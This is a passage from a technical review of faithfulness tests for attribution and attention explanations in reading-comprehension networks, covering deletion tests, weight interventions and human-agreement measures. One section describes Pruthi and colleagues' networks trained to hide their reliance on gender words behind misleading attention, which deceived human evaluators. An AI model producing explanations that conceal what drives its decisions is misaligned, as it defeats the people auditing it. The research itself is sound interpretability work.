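After training, scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downwards, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly. The ranking of the segments also changed under all four methods. Agreement between the rankings before and after training ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

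Trinh and colleagues also measured how well the top-ranked segments accounted for the original models' accuracy. If $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the share of correct answers, their two measures are

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{top-}k\text{ only}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{no context}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{no context}}}, \qquad \text{removal impact} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without top-}k}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{no context}}}.$$

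Utility and removal impact are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness based on the number of correct answers instead of probabilities. For Qwen3 32B, the three segments that TracLLM ranked highest had a utility of 1.00 but a removal impact of 0.44. These segments alone provided the whole benefit of the context, but deleting them removed less than half of it, so the other three segments must have contained much of the same information.

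Finally, Trinh and colleagues tried to use the scores to separate the two sources of knowledge. They reasoned that if a relevant segment has a low score, the model probably knows its content already. The best method labelled 52% of the segments correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen segment from one source scores higher than one from the other. It was about 0.5, which is also what guessing would give.

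Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods give unfaithful attributions when the model already has the knowledge. Whether they are right depends on what "contribute" means. If an explanation is supposed to show what the answer depended on, a segment's score should fall once the model can answer without it. The lower scores are then correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that the segment is irrelevant. However, someone checking whether a document supports an answer could miss the sentence they need because of its low score.

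The labelling test's design also makes the failure to separate the sources less surprising. Trinh and colleagues kept only questions that the model could answer without context after training but not before. The model may have needed neither kind of segment to answer these, so there may have been little difference for any method to find. The labels also record where a segment came from, not how the model used it.

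Their experiment exposes a gap in the usual measures. The top-$k$ drop and the LDS both rely on deletion, so a method can score well on them without revealing that the model could answer without the passage. ContextCite had an LDS of 0.97 with Llama on TyDiQA, a multilingual question set. Running the same question without the passage takes little compute and helps guard against this problem. If the chosen option is already far ahead in that run, low scores for the passage's sentences are ambiguous.

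### Are shortened passages a fair test?

Models usually train on complete texts, so a model that becomes less confident after a deletion may have lost evidence, or may be reacting to an unusual text. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem, because the shortened text doesn't come from the same distribution as the training data.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this version of the objection is too weak. If an experimenter removes words from the input to one trained model and its prediction changes, the removal clearly caused the change. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model has learned nothing about inputs unlike any in that data. Its reaction to such inputs therefore depends partly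 on accidents such as the random initial values of its parameters.

They give the example of a BERT network trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with BERT's marker for a missing word. This marker never appeared in the training data for the task, so the network's response to it has little to do with the task, yet every explanation depends on that response.

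With sentence deletion, the problem is more serious for some passages than for others. In the tissue passage, deleting sentence 2 leaves "them" in sentence 3 with nothing to refer to. In an OpenBookQA passage, deleting one of the 30 facts leaves a list that looks much the same. Sufficiency is the riskier measure in both cases, because keeping only one sentence changes the text more than deleting one.

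Hase and colleagues' solution was to add a shortened copy of each training example, which kept between 5% and 50% of the words and had the same correct answer. Accuracy on normal texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and the networks were much more robust to deletions. A designer who plans to make claims about the evidence a network uses could train it this way from the start. The method doesn't help with an existing network, since the extra training produces a different one.

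Another reply is to train a new network for each kind of deletion. Berzak and colleagues did this with OneStopQA, where annotators had marked the text that contains the answer and the text that the third option refers to:

| Passage in training and testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 86.0% |
| Only the text with the answer | 87.3% |
| Without the text for the third option | 87.2% |
| Without the text with the answer | 41.1% |
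| No passage | 37.2% |

The results are clear, and unfamiliar input can't explain them, though the difference in length might play a small part, since the text with the answer averages 38 words and the text for the third option 16. But each row describes a different network. Together the rows show where the passage contains useful information. That is a property of the questions, and a network trained on complete passages might still get some of its answers in another way.

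Training a current language model is often impossible, but one could put examples of shortened texts in the prompt. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tried this by deleting all the nouns. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the language model OLMo 3 32B kept 72% of its above-chance performance with five examples in the prompt, whether or not the examples had their nouns. Training RoBERTa on texts without nouns recovered most of the lost performance, so a few examples in the prompt are apparently no substitute for training.

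When we can't retrain the model, the most practical solution is a control deletion. We delete the sentence of interest in one run and another sentence of similar length in a separate run. Both texts are then about equally unusual, so any difference between the two effects is more likely to come from the content. *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) used this design to test whether language models rely on particular passages retrieved by a search program. Deleting the relevant passage lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 77.6 points. The share was 81.4 points higher after a control deletion than after deletion of the relevant passage. The 64 cases were selected because the passage had made the difference in earlier runs, so the effect on ordinary questions would probably be much smaller.

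A control deletion doesn't fully answer the objection from Hase and colleagues, because a network's starting values could still affect how it reacts to losing one sentence rather than another. If the claim is about a model design rather than one trained network, repeating the test on several training runs would show how much the starting values matter.

### A test for the evidence filter

Yu and colleagues report no deletion test of any kind, although OpenBookQA's 500 development questions, with their annotated core facts, are well suited to one. With the trained network, the test would go like this:

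1. Run the network without any of the 30 sentences, but leave its second set of inputs, which contains no passage, as it is. If accuracy hardly changes, the retrieved sentences have little overall effect on the network's accuracy.
2. Select the questions for which the search program retrieved the core fact. The others can't tell us anything about it.
3. For each of these questions, delete each of the 30 sentences in turn from all four options' texts. Record the margin between the originally chosen option and its nearest rival.
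4. Rank the 30 sentences by how much the margin falls. Compare the core fact's rank with what we would expect from a random sentence.

If the core fact matters no more than any other sentence, its rank is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 30, with an average of 15.5 and a standard deviation of about 8.7. With 400 usable questions, the standard error of the average rank is about 0.43, so an average below 14.6 would be hard to explain by chance. The test would require about 50,000 runs of BERT-large on short texts and no new annotations.

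Some core facts would rank low for harmless reasons, because the question doesn't need the fact or because another retrieved sentence may contain the same information. Deleting the core fact together with any duplicates, and comparing the result with deleting random groups of the same size, would address the second case.

A good average rank would show that the network uses evidence, but BERT might do so without the filter. The same test should therefore include the version that Yu and colleagues trained without a filter. If the filter works as intended, the core fact should rank higher in the network with the filter. Ranks are better than margins for this comparison because a filter can enlarge all the margins without changing which sentences matter most.

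If the core fact ranked higher with the filter, that would be the first direct support for the idea behind the filter. But the two networks were trained separately, and their BERT parameters also differ. To find out what $\alpha$ and $\beta$ contribute, we would have to change those two numbers and keep the rest of the network fixed.

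## Changing the weights and watching the answer

A weight intervention changes numbers inside the network without changing the text. If a set of weights shows what an answer depended on, changing those weights should usually change the answer. Yu and colleagues compared separately trained versions of their network, but they don't report changing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in a trained one. Researchers have mostly run such tests on attention weights, which they have argued about since 2019.

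### Shuffled, equal and zeroed weights

The three sentences of the tissue passage have attention weights of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.73. An experimenter can shuffle these weights, make them all equal, or set the largest to zero and rescale the others so that they still add up to one. The experimenter can also search for weights that differ as much as possible from the originals but give almost the same answer.

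The table applies the first three changes to two imaginary networks. In the first, each sentence's vector contains information from that sentence only. If all the weight were on sentence 1, 2 or 3, option C would lead option A by 0, 1 or 4 points, respectively. In the second, an encoder has mixed information from all the sentences before attention, so the three leads would be 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1.

| Weights on sentences 1, 2 and 3 | C's lead, separate sentences | C's lead, mixed sentences |
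|---|---|---|
| Original (0.12, 0.15, 0.73) | 3.07 | 3.06 |
| Shuffled (0.73, 0.12, 0.15) | 0.72 | 2.94 |
| Equal (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Largest set to zero (0.44, 0.56, 0) | 0.56 | 2.96 |

In the first network, the search for very different weights would fail, because any weights that keep the lead at 3.07 must give sentence 3 a weight between 0.69 and 0.77. In the second, any weights produce a lead between 2.9 and 3.1, so a heatmap could peak at any sentence. But the sentence about viruses may still produce C's whole lead in the second network, because the encoder could have copied its content into the other two vectors. So when changing the weights doesn't change the answer, we learn only that the weights matter little, not which sentences the answer depends on.

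### Attention in question answering

Jain and Wallace (2019) ran such tests in *Attention is not Explanation* on several language tasks, including two kinds of question answering. In the first, a network fills in a missing name in a statement about a CNN news article. In the second, bAbI, it reads a short artificial story and answers a question that requires one, two or three supporting facts.

Before changing any weights, the researchers checked whether attention agreed with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient and the effect of deleting the word. The gradient is how fast the output changes when the word's input changes slightly while the attention weights stay fixed. They used a recurrent encoder, which mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector, and an "averaging" encoder, which processes each word on its own.

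| Questions | Attention and gradient, recurrent | Attention and deletion, recurrent | Attention and gradient, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, one fact | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three facts | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

The numbers are Kendall rank correlations. If there are no ties, a value of 0.20 means the two measures order 60% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance, and a value of 0.84 means they do so for 92%.

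The reason for the difference between the encoders is visible in the gradient. Suppose the score is $\sum_i a_i\,(w \cdot h_i)$, where $a_i$ is the attention weight on position $i$ and $h_i$ is the vector there. With the averaging encoder, word $t$ affects only its own vector, so the gradient for that word is

$$a_t\; w \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

With the recurrent encoder, the word affects every vector, and the gradient is

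$$\sum_i a_i\; w \cdot \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_t}.$$

The first formula multiplies everything else by the word's own attention weight. In the second, a word with almost no attention can still have a large gradient because its content reaches the output through its neighbours.

The formulas also imply that some of the agreement for the averaging encoder is automatic, since the gradient contains the attention weight as a factor. The deletion measure doesn't have this problem, and the averaging encoder still did better on it, by about 0.375 on average across Jain and Wallace's tasks. However, the averaging encoder was markedly worse at answering questions. Its attention weights were easier to interpret partly because it left out the mixing that helped the other network answer them.

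A low correlation could also mean that the gradient is the faulty measure. Chaszczewicz (2023) reports a later objection in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that testing for agreement assumes one of the two methods is nearly ideal. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or deletions as the truth, but they think attention's poor agreement with both should worry people who rely on it.

They then shuffled the trained networks' attention weights 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output, which was often small even when one word had most of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output probabilities by at most 0.05 in question answering, or 0.01 in classification.

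In one bAbI story, John and Sandra travel to the garden in separate sentences, and the question is where Sandra is. The network's attention peaked on "garden" in the sentence about Sandra. The search moved the peak to "garden" in the sentence about John, and the output changed by only 0.003. A person looking at a heatmap of the changed weights would conclude that the network had used the wrong sentence.

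The new weights select the same word, which weakens this example. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) point this out in *Attention is not not Explanation* and add that shuffling the weights had a considerable effect on the CNN questions. The Sandra example does show that the final layer would have produced the same answer from either occurrence of "garden". We would have to delete the sentence about Sandra to find out whether the network's answer depended on it.

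### How mixing makes the weights unimportant

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, examined the mixing more directly. Their networks classified texts into two classes, with attention on top of a recurrent encoder. Because the final layer was linear, they could calculate what the network would predict if one position had all the attention.

On AG News, a set of news articles, a single position on its own would have given an average probability of 0.887, where 0.5 means no preference between the two classes. Most positions already contained the answer, as in the second imaginary network above. When Tutek and Šnajder trained the network to keep each word's vector close to the word itself, the average fell to 0.615.

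The weights also became more important to performance, measured here by the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 100. Shuffling the weights lowered the score by 3.9 points in the original network and 14.6 in the new one. With normal weights, the new network scored 95.0, only slightly below the original's 95.9. Designers can therefore use training to make attention weights more informative, with a small reduction in accuracy on this task.

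Extra layers had the opposite effect. On film reviews, making the attention weights equal lowered the score by 10.0 points with one recurrent layer, 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three. Tutek and Šnajder call these results far from conclusive. If the pattern holds more widely, weights that act on the output of a deep network will tend to have less effect on the answer. The last of Yu and colleagues' filters is in this position, because it acts on vectors that BERT has mixed 24 times.

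### Which weights change the decision

An explanation is more useful if it identifies the few items that a decision depends on. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights do this in networks that sort reviews and questions into five or ten classes. In some of these networks, the last attention layer weights whole sentences, which are reasonably comparable to evidence in a passage.

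Serrano and Smith set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest, and compared the effect with that of zeroing another weight chosen at random. The largest weight usually had more effect. But neither change altered the decisions of the sentence-based networks with recurrent encoders in 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, depending on the dataset, although the texts averaged only 4 to 16 sentences. A review can express the same opinion in several sentences, so part of this result comes from the problem of duplicated evidence.

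To deal with duplicates, they zeroed the attention weights one after another, from the largest down, until the decision changed. They compared this attention order with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every network with an encoder, the texts on which the gradient order changed the decision sooner outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In networks without an encoder, the decision changed after far fewer removals, and the attention order generally did as well as the gradient order or better.

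The gradient order may succeed partly because it ranks an item by how much extra weight on it would raise the probability of the chosen class. An item with a large attention weight can support a different class, and zeroing that weight makes the original decision more secure. Attention weights can't distinguish these items from ones that support the chosen class. Chrysostomou and Aletras found a similar difference when they deleted words from the text. With one common type of attention, deleting the word with the largest weight changed 8.4% of predictions, compared with 11.7% for the word with the largest product of weight and gradient.

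### Is a different set of weights a different explanation?

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected mainly that Jain and Wallace's search treats the weights as free numbers, although a trained part of the network computes them, and that it looks for new weights separately for each text. There may be no single network that would produce all of these alternative weights, in which case nobody would see them in a heatmap.

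They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. If either of two sentences is enough to answer the question, an explanation that cites one of them is correct but incomplete. Jain and Wallace accepted that this can happen, but argued that the model should then highlight all the plausible explanations.

To make the tests fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four experiments with recurrent networks on two-class problems. The first was to train networks with equal attention weights. On two sets of news texts, this barely affected performance, so they excluded both: "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." They kept four datasets, two of hospital records and two of film reviews (SST contains single sentences and IMDb whole reviews). Here are their F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

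| Network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, normal attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, learns its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, weights from the normal network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
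| Word by word, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The second experiment repeated the training with eight random seeds to find out how much attention varies without interference. On SST, the weights were similar from run to run. For patients without diabetes, they varied a lot, so it is less surprising that a search could find very different weights for the same predictions.

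For the third, they trained an "adversary", a complete network that imitates the original's predictions using attention weights as different from the original's as possible. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69. On all four datasets, they found adversaries with an average divergence above 0.4 and F1 scores within 0.01 of the original's. On most of the datasets, though, pushing the attention further away reduced accuracy more than the search for each text had suggested.

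The last four rows of the table come from the fourth experiment, in which a simple network reads each word without its context and combines the words using weights from elsewhere. Weights from the normal recurrent network worked better than those the simple network learned for itself. Weights from the adversary were usually much worse. On IMDb, the adversary scored 0.905, but the simple network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights. The adversary had presumably moved information between positions, so its weights were meaningful only with its own encoder.

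These results show that trained attention isn't arbitrary. But a word can be useful for the task without having influenced the original network, so the simple network's success doesn't establish that the weights are faithful. The adversary doesn't establish that they are unfaithful either, since it is a different network and may work differently. Its existence means that we can't infer the attention weights from the answers. Both sides would need to remove text from the original network's input to settle whether its weights describe its own use of a text.

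### Attention that hides what the network uses

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained networks to give almost no attention to certain words while still using them. The objection about detached weights does not apply here, because the networks compute the misleading weights themselves.

In one task, a network classifies the subject of a short biography as a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues selected the data so that gender was a useful clue. Removing words such as "she" lowered one network's accuracy from 96.4% to 93.8%. With a version of BERT, they reduced the highest attention on these words in any head from 99.7% to less than 0.001%, while accuracy fell from 97.2% to 97.1%.

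Three graduate students then looked at biographies highlighted to show a recurrent network's attention. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original attention, but none when they saw the manipulated attention, although the network was about as accurate and its accuracy still relied on gender. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for how well they captured the reasons for the predictions, compared with 3.00 for the original highlights.

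A weight intervention helps explain how this was possible. On a task where pronouns determine the correct label, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero. The recurrent network still got more than 99% of cases right because its encoder had already passed the information to neighbouring words. The accuracy of a network without such mixing fell to about 50%. That network had given the pronouns larger vectors, which let them affect the answer even when their attention weights were small.

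This experiment shows that a low weight on a sentence doesn't prove that the network ignored it, so someone checking a network for a forbidden influence can't rely on the weights. It doesn't measure how often attention weights are misleading in practice, because nobody trains an ordinary reading network to hide its evidence.

### Does a large weight mean support?

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) test the common assumption that the sentence with the largest weight supports the answer. They remove the part of the input $x^*$ whose explanation weight $e^*$ is largest in absolute value. The resulting drop in the probability of the model's original answer, $\Delta C$, is the comprehensiveness of $x^*$ alone.

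Removing $x^*$ should lower the probability ($\Delta C > 0$) if the weight $e^*$ is positive and raise it if the weight is negative. The explanation fails, a "faithfulness violation", when $e^*\,\Delta C < 0$.

Liu and colleagues measured how often this happened on restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news articles and questions about images:

| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | Questions about images |
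|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

In 28% to 40% of cases, the model became more confident after losing the item with the most attention. Common measures such as comprehensiveness hardly detected this problem, partly because they average over many items.

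Liu and colleagues emphasise the missing sign as a cause of violations. But multiplying the weights by the size of the gradient, which leaves them all positive, reduced violations slightly more than multiplying by the sign did. Some of the improvement must therefore come from picking a more suitable item.

Cross-option weights can be negative, but the sign of a weight doesn't tell us whether one option counts for or against another. In the evidence filter, $\beta$ is about −1.07 and multiplies the vectors of the other options. Before layer normalisation, option D adds $\beta s_D$ to A's score, where $s_D$ is the score D would have without the filter. D therefore lowers A's score by about 1.07 if $s_D$ is 1 and raises it by the same amount if $s_D$ is −1.

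The violation test is easy to apply here. For each question, it leaves out one rival's term, $\beta h_j$, from the chosen option's filtered vector. If the minus sign means "counts against", the chosen option's score should rise. If the score falls about as often as it rises, the sign does not mean that.

### The dispute in the age of language models

Most of these experiments used small recurrent networks with one layer of attention. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), the results helped move the field from looking at attention to intervening on individual heads. Several recent experiments with language models suggest the original worry was justified, although few of them concern evidence in a passage.

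In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention that four language models give to articles, prepositions and punctuation. They added a constant to the scores of these tokens before the softmax, in all layers and heads. Average attention on the tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but the models' predictions didn't improve. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model showed no effect, the larger Llama model perhaps got worse, and gains and losses roughly cancelled out in OPT-1.3B.

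In OPT-1.3B, however, replacing prepositions usually did more damage than replacing the same number of other words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such words contribute through the content of their vectors and that the amount of attention matters little. The models they tested had at most 3.2 billion parameters. Their check that attention had shifted covered only words five positions away, but the expected effects were missing at distances of 40 to 90. Increasing attention uniformly could also help in some heads and hurt in others.

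*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) looked at a different failure, in which a model uses a word that the prompt forbids. It reports that average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when the model avoided it. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The average heatmap could not have been used to tell the two outcomes apart, although averaging over heads can hide a single head that makes the difference.

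In *Warranted Attention*, Yu and Ha (2026) accept that attention and influence differ, and give a network a separate number for each. A learned gate between 0.05 and 1 multiplies each item's contribution after attention has weighted it. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, the task was to pick out the passages that support an answer. The gates averaged 0.89 for supporting passages and about 0.5 for distracting ones, although training included no labels for the gates.

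The gates agree well with the labels and look like the sort of evidence weight that Yu and colleagues had hoped for, but they had little effect on which passages the network chose. It chose unsupported passages 22.2% of the time, compared with 22.7% for a network that had the same extra connections and gates fixed at 1. The two networks were trained separately, so the one with fixed gates may have learned to ignore distractors in another way.

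### A protocol for a cross-option matrix

For a cross-option matrix like the evidence filter, the usual changes need some adjustment. Shuffling the entries outside the diagonal does nothing, because they all equal $\beta$. Making all 16 entries equal doesn't switch off the comparison either, because of the residual connection. The ratio $r$, which measures how much of the options' shared part survives, shows what each change really does. These settings start from the trained values in the first six layers:

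| Setting | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1.342 | −1.069 | −0.254 |
| Identity matrix | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All entries equal to the trained average | −0.467 | −0.467 | −0.866 |
| Both negative, same function | −0.781 | −0.100 | −0.254 |
| Sign of $\beta$ reversed | 1.342 | 1.069 | 4.36 |

One test replaces the matrix with the identity ($r = 1$), so that every option keeps its own vector and isn't compared with the others. Layer normalisation and everything else stay in place. The trained network needs the comparison if many answers change, and doesn't if almost none do. The experimenter should count changes in each direction, because opposite changes cancel out in the overall accuracy. If 40 of OpenBookQA's 500 development questions go from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, chance is an unlikely explanation.

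A large change still has two possible causes. The comparison may provide useful information, or the later layers may work poorly on vectors whose $r$ is not near −0.25 because such vectors were rare in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this concern in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that scores predict the effects of interventions and that training has prepared the model for those interventions.

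One remedy is to move $r$ in small steps from −0.25 to 1, because a gradual decline is easier than a sudden collapse to attribute to the lost comparison. Another is to use the identity in some training batches. Yu and colleagues trained a separate network without a filter, but BERT could adapt to the filter's absence, so that comparison tests only whether the design needs one.

Changing the 24 filters one at a time can miss joint effects. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that a complete account of $n$ components requires $2^n$ runs, or almost 17 million per question here. A practical choice is to replace all 24 together, then each one alone, and then the first six as a group, since their identical values suggest they may do very little.

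**Resetting the matrix to its starting values** keeps the trained BERT and undoes only the training of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the answers stay the same, training those two numbers contributed nothing, and their signs can't be something the network learned about evidence. This is the likely result for this filter, because its trained values are probably close to where they started. If the answers change, the small differences between layers matter. An experimenter without the original code could approximate the reset by giving all 24 filters the values of the first six.

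Starting values can strongly influence weights that look learned. One type of attention in Tutek and Šnajder's networks always ended up uniform with their software's default starting values. After they changed only how they drew those values, the attention learned to distinguish between words.

The model can be retrained from several seeds, which must also change the starting values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and include some pairs with equal signs. Otherwise, opposite signs could appear in every run just because the runs started with them. The filter also needs a higher learning rate than BERT, or it will hardly move. If $r$ ends up in the same range wherever it starts, training favours that amount of subtraction. If $r$ stays near its starting value and accuracy is similar in all runs, the amount doesn't matter much and BERT adapts to whatever amount is used. If the signs were random, the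 probability of opposite signs in all of eight runs would be 1 in 256.

The setting with two negative values has the same $r$ as the trained one, so it computes the same function and should leave the answers unchanged. If it does, the signs alone can't explain the answers; otherwise, the experimenter has probably made a mistake. Reversing only the sign of $\beta$ is a useful contrast because it makes the shared part more than four times as large relative to the differences. If the answers don't change even then, the filter has little influence on them.

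For attention between options, as in the Option Comparison Network, the closest equivalent of the identity test is to make the weights equal. If the network does just as well, the words with the highest weights have no special role.

These tests all measure whether the matrix affects the answers. To connect it with evidence, we have to change the weights and the text together. We can run the deletion test for OpenBookQA's core facts twice in the trained network, once with the trained filter and once with the identity, keeping BERT the same. If the core fact's average rank is 9 with the trained filter and 13 with the identity, the filter makes the network depend more on the evidence. If the rank is 9 both times but many answers still change, the filter affects the answers in some other way, perhaps by favouring the option that is least like the rest.

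## Agreement with human readers is a different question

Researchers often compare a network's weights with human judgments or reading behavior. They ask annotators to mark the sentences that support an answer, ask volunteers to rate highlighted text, or record where readers look. These methods measure plausibility, not whether the network used the text.

### Sentences that people mark

The usual measure of agreement is the F1 score, here a combination of precision $P$ (the share of the selected sentences that people also marked) and recall $R$ (the share of the marked sentences that were selected):

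$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose an annotator marks sentences 1 and 3 of the tissue passage because the answer connects colds with viruses. Weights that pick out only sentence 3 have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Weights that pick out sentences 2 and 3 have 0.5 on all three measures.

RACE does not come with marked evidence. For *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension*, two annotators marked the evidence for 500 middle-school questions. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For 10.8% of the questions, at least one of them marked nothing, because the question concerned the whole passage or needed outside knowledge. The remaining questions averaged 2.1 evidence sentences, with a maximum of eight.

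The paper compares these marks with the sentences selected by a trained extractor and by a simple rule. The rule picks up to three sentences that contain as many words as possible from the correct option and, with a tenth of the weight, from the question. Measured against the marks, the rule had an F1 of 59.9 out of 100 and the extractor 57.5. But when an early GPT model answered from the selected sentences alone, it got 73.2% of the middle-school development questions right with the rule's sentences and 63.2% with the extractor's. The rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the correct option. Still, two selections can match the human marks about equally well and have very different effects on a network.

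What people mark also depends on their instructions. For *PALRACE* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), at least 26 people annotated each of 800 high-school questions from RACE. They saw the question without its options and could mark at most five words of the passage. At least a week later, they answered questions from the marked words alone, with each remaining word replaced by a row of z's. They got 73.4% right. On questions about facts, accuracy was about the same with the marked words as with the whole passage (79.0% against 78.7%), but on questions about the writer's purpose it was much lower (65.0% against 78.8%).

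Zou and colleagues also gave networks only the sentences that contained the five most frequently marked words. BERT-large improved from 70.9% to 81.1%, which suggests that it had often failed to use sentences that people considered decisive when it was given the full passage. But some of the gain may come from extra training on the shortened passages.

*ExpMRC* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for this kind of agreement, with about 11,000 pieces of marked evidence for 4,000 questions. Its multiple-choice parts are RACE+, a new set of English exam questions similar to RACE, and C³, from Chinese exams. Annotators read the question and the correct answer, then copied the shortest piece of the passage that supported it. They skipped questions that needed outside knowledge, questions about the main idea or best title, and questions whose evidence would just repeat the question and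 answer. They also had to check that the evidence was enough to identify the correct answer. In RACE+, the evidence averages 23 words, from passages of more than 300.

The benchmark uses F1 to score the word overlap between the selected and the marked evidence. A joint score multiplies the answer score by the evidence score for each question and averages the results. The table shows test scores for people and for simple selection rules combined with large pre-trained networks. For SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from the passage, the rule selects the sentence that contains the network's answer. For the other two, it selects the sentence with the greatest word overlap with the question and the network's chosen option.

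| Questions | Selected by | Answer | Evidence | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | People | 91.3 | 92.9 | 84.7 |
| SQuAD | Rule | 92.3 | 89.6 | 83.6 |
| RACE+ | People | 93.6 | 90.5 | 84.4 |
| RACE+ | Rule | 68.1 | 42.5 | 31.3 |
| C³ | People | 94.3 | 97.7 | 90.0 |
| C³ | Rule | 72.0 | 58.4 | 46.0 |

These rules use the network's answer but nothing from inside the network. They would assign the same evidence to two networks that chose the same option for different reasons. On SQuAD, such a rule comes close to human scores, so a high score on this benchmark can't be a sign of faithfulness. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a textual explanation doesn't necessarily describe a model's inner mechanism, but consider it useful anyway.

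The low scores on RACE+ mostly show that matching words works badly when the options reword the passage, so they don't show unfaithfulness either. Starting from the correct answer instead of the network's choice raised the evidence score on the development questions only from 48.0 to 49.9.

Another drawback of the joint score is that a wrong option counts as zero, even if the evidence explains the mistake. In one example from the RACE annotation work, the question is whom to call about lost keys, and the extractor selected a neighbouring notice with a different phone number. A network that chose a wrong option because of that notice would score zero even if it cited the notice as its evidence.

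The annotators also mostly marked evidence for the right answer and seldom marked evidence against the others. A network that compares options might choose C in the tissue question partly because sentence 2 made option A less likely. Citing sentence 2 would then lower its F1, even though the purpose of comparing options is to use such sentences.

### Where people look

Eye-tracking doesn't require instructions about what to mark. Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, recorded the eye movements of 23 native English speakers as they read 32 film plots from the MovieQA dataset. Each plot had 200 to 250 words and came with a question and five answer options.

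The study compared the readers' gaze with attention in the nine best networks of each of three kinds: LSTMs (recurrent networks), CNNs (which process short stretches of words) and XLNet, a pre-trained transformer. For the LSTMs and CNNs, it used the attention weights on words. For XLNet, it used each word's largest weight in the last of 24 layers, rescaled so that these weights added up to one.

To measure the difference between human gaze $H$ and model attention $M$, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

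$$D(H \,\|\, M) = \sum_x H(x)\,\ln\frac{H(x)}{M(x)}$$

The divergence is zero if the attention weights match the readers' gaze exactly. If readers of the tissue passage divided their gaze 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 over the three sentences, the divergence would be 0.04 for attention weights of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.73, and 0.77 for weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Sood and colleagues then checked whether the divergence was lower for plots on which more of the nine networks answered correctly. A negative correlation means more human-like attention went with more correct answers.

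| Networks | Accuracy on MovieQA | Correlation between divergence and number correct |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.4% | −0.73 |
| CNN | 82.6% | −0.72 |
| XLNet | 91.0% | −0.16 (not significant) |

For the LSTMs and CNNs, attention closer to human gaze was associated with higher accuracy. This was not true of XLNet, the most accurate of the three, and its attention was significantly further from human gaze than the LSTMs'. Sood and colleagues conclude that different designs seem to learn different attention strategies and that more human-like attention doesn't guarantee the best performance.

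The correlations are less informative than they look. Sood and colleagues chose 16 plots because most LSTMs and CNNs had failed on them and 16 because most had succeeded, and different people read the two sets. The strong correlations may therefore partly reflect differences between the two sets of plots and readers. XLNet's performance varied little, if at all. Sood and colleagues say that all nine XLNet networks always answered correctly, but this can't be quite exact, because a correlation can't be calculated when performance never varies. They also compared the LSTMs with only the last layer of XLNet's attention, and another layer might have been more similar to human attention.

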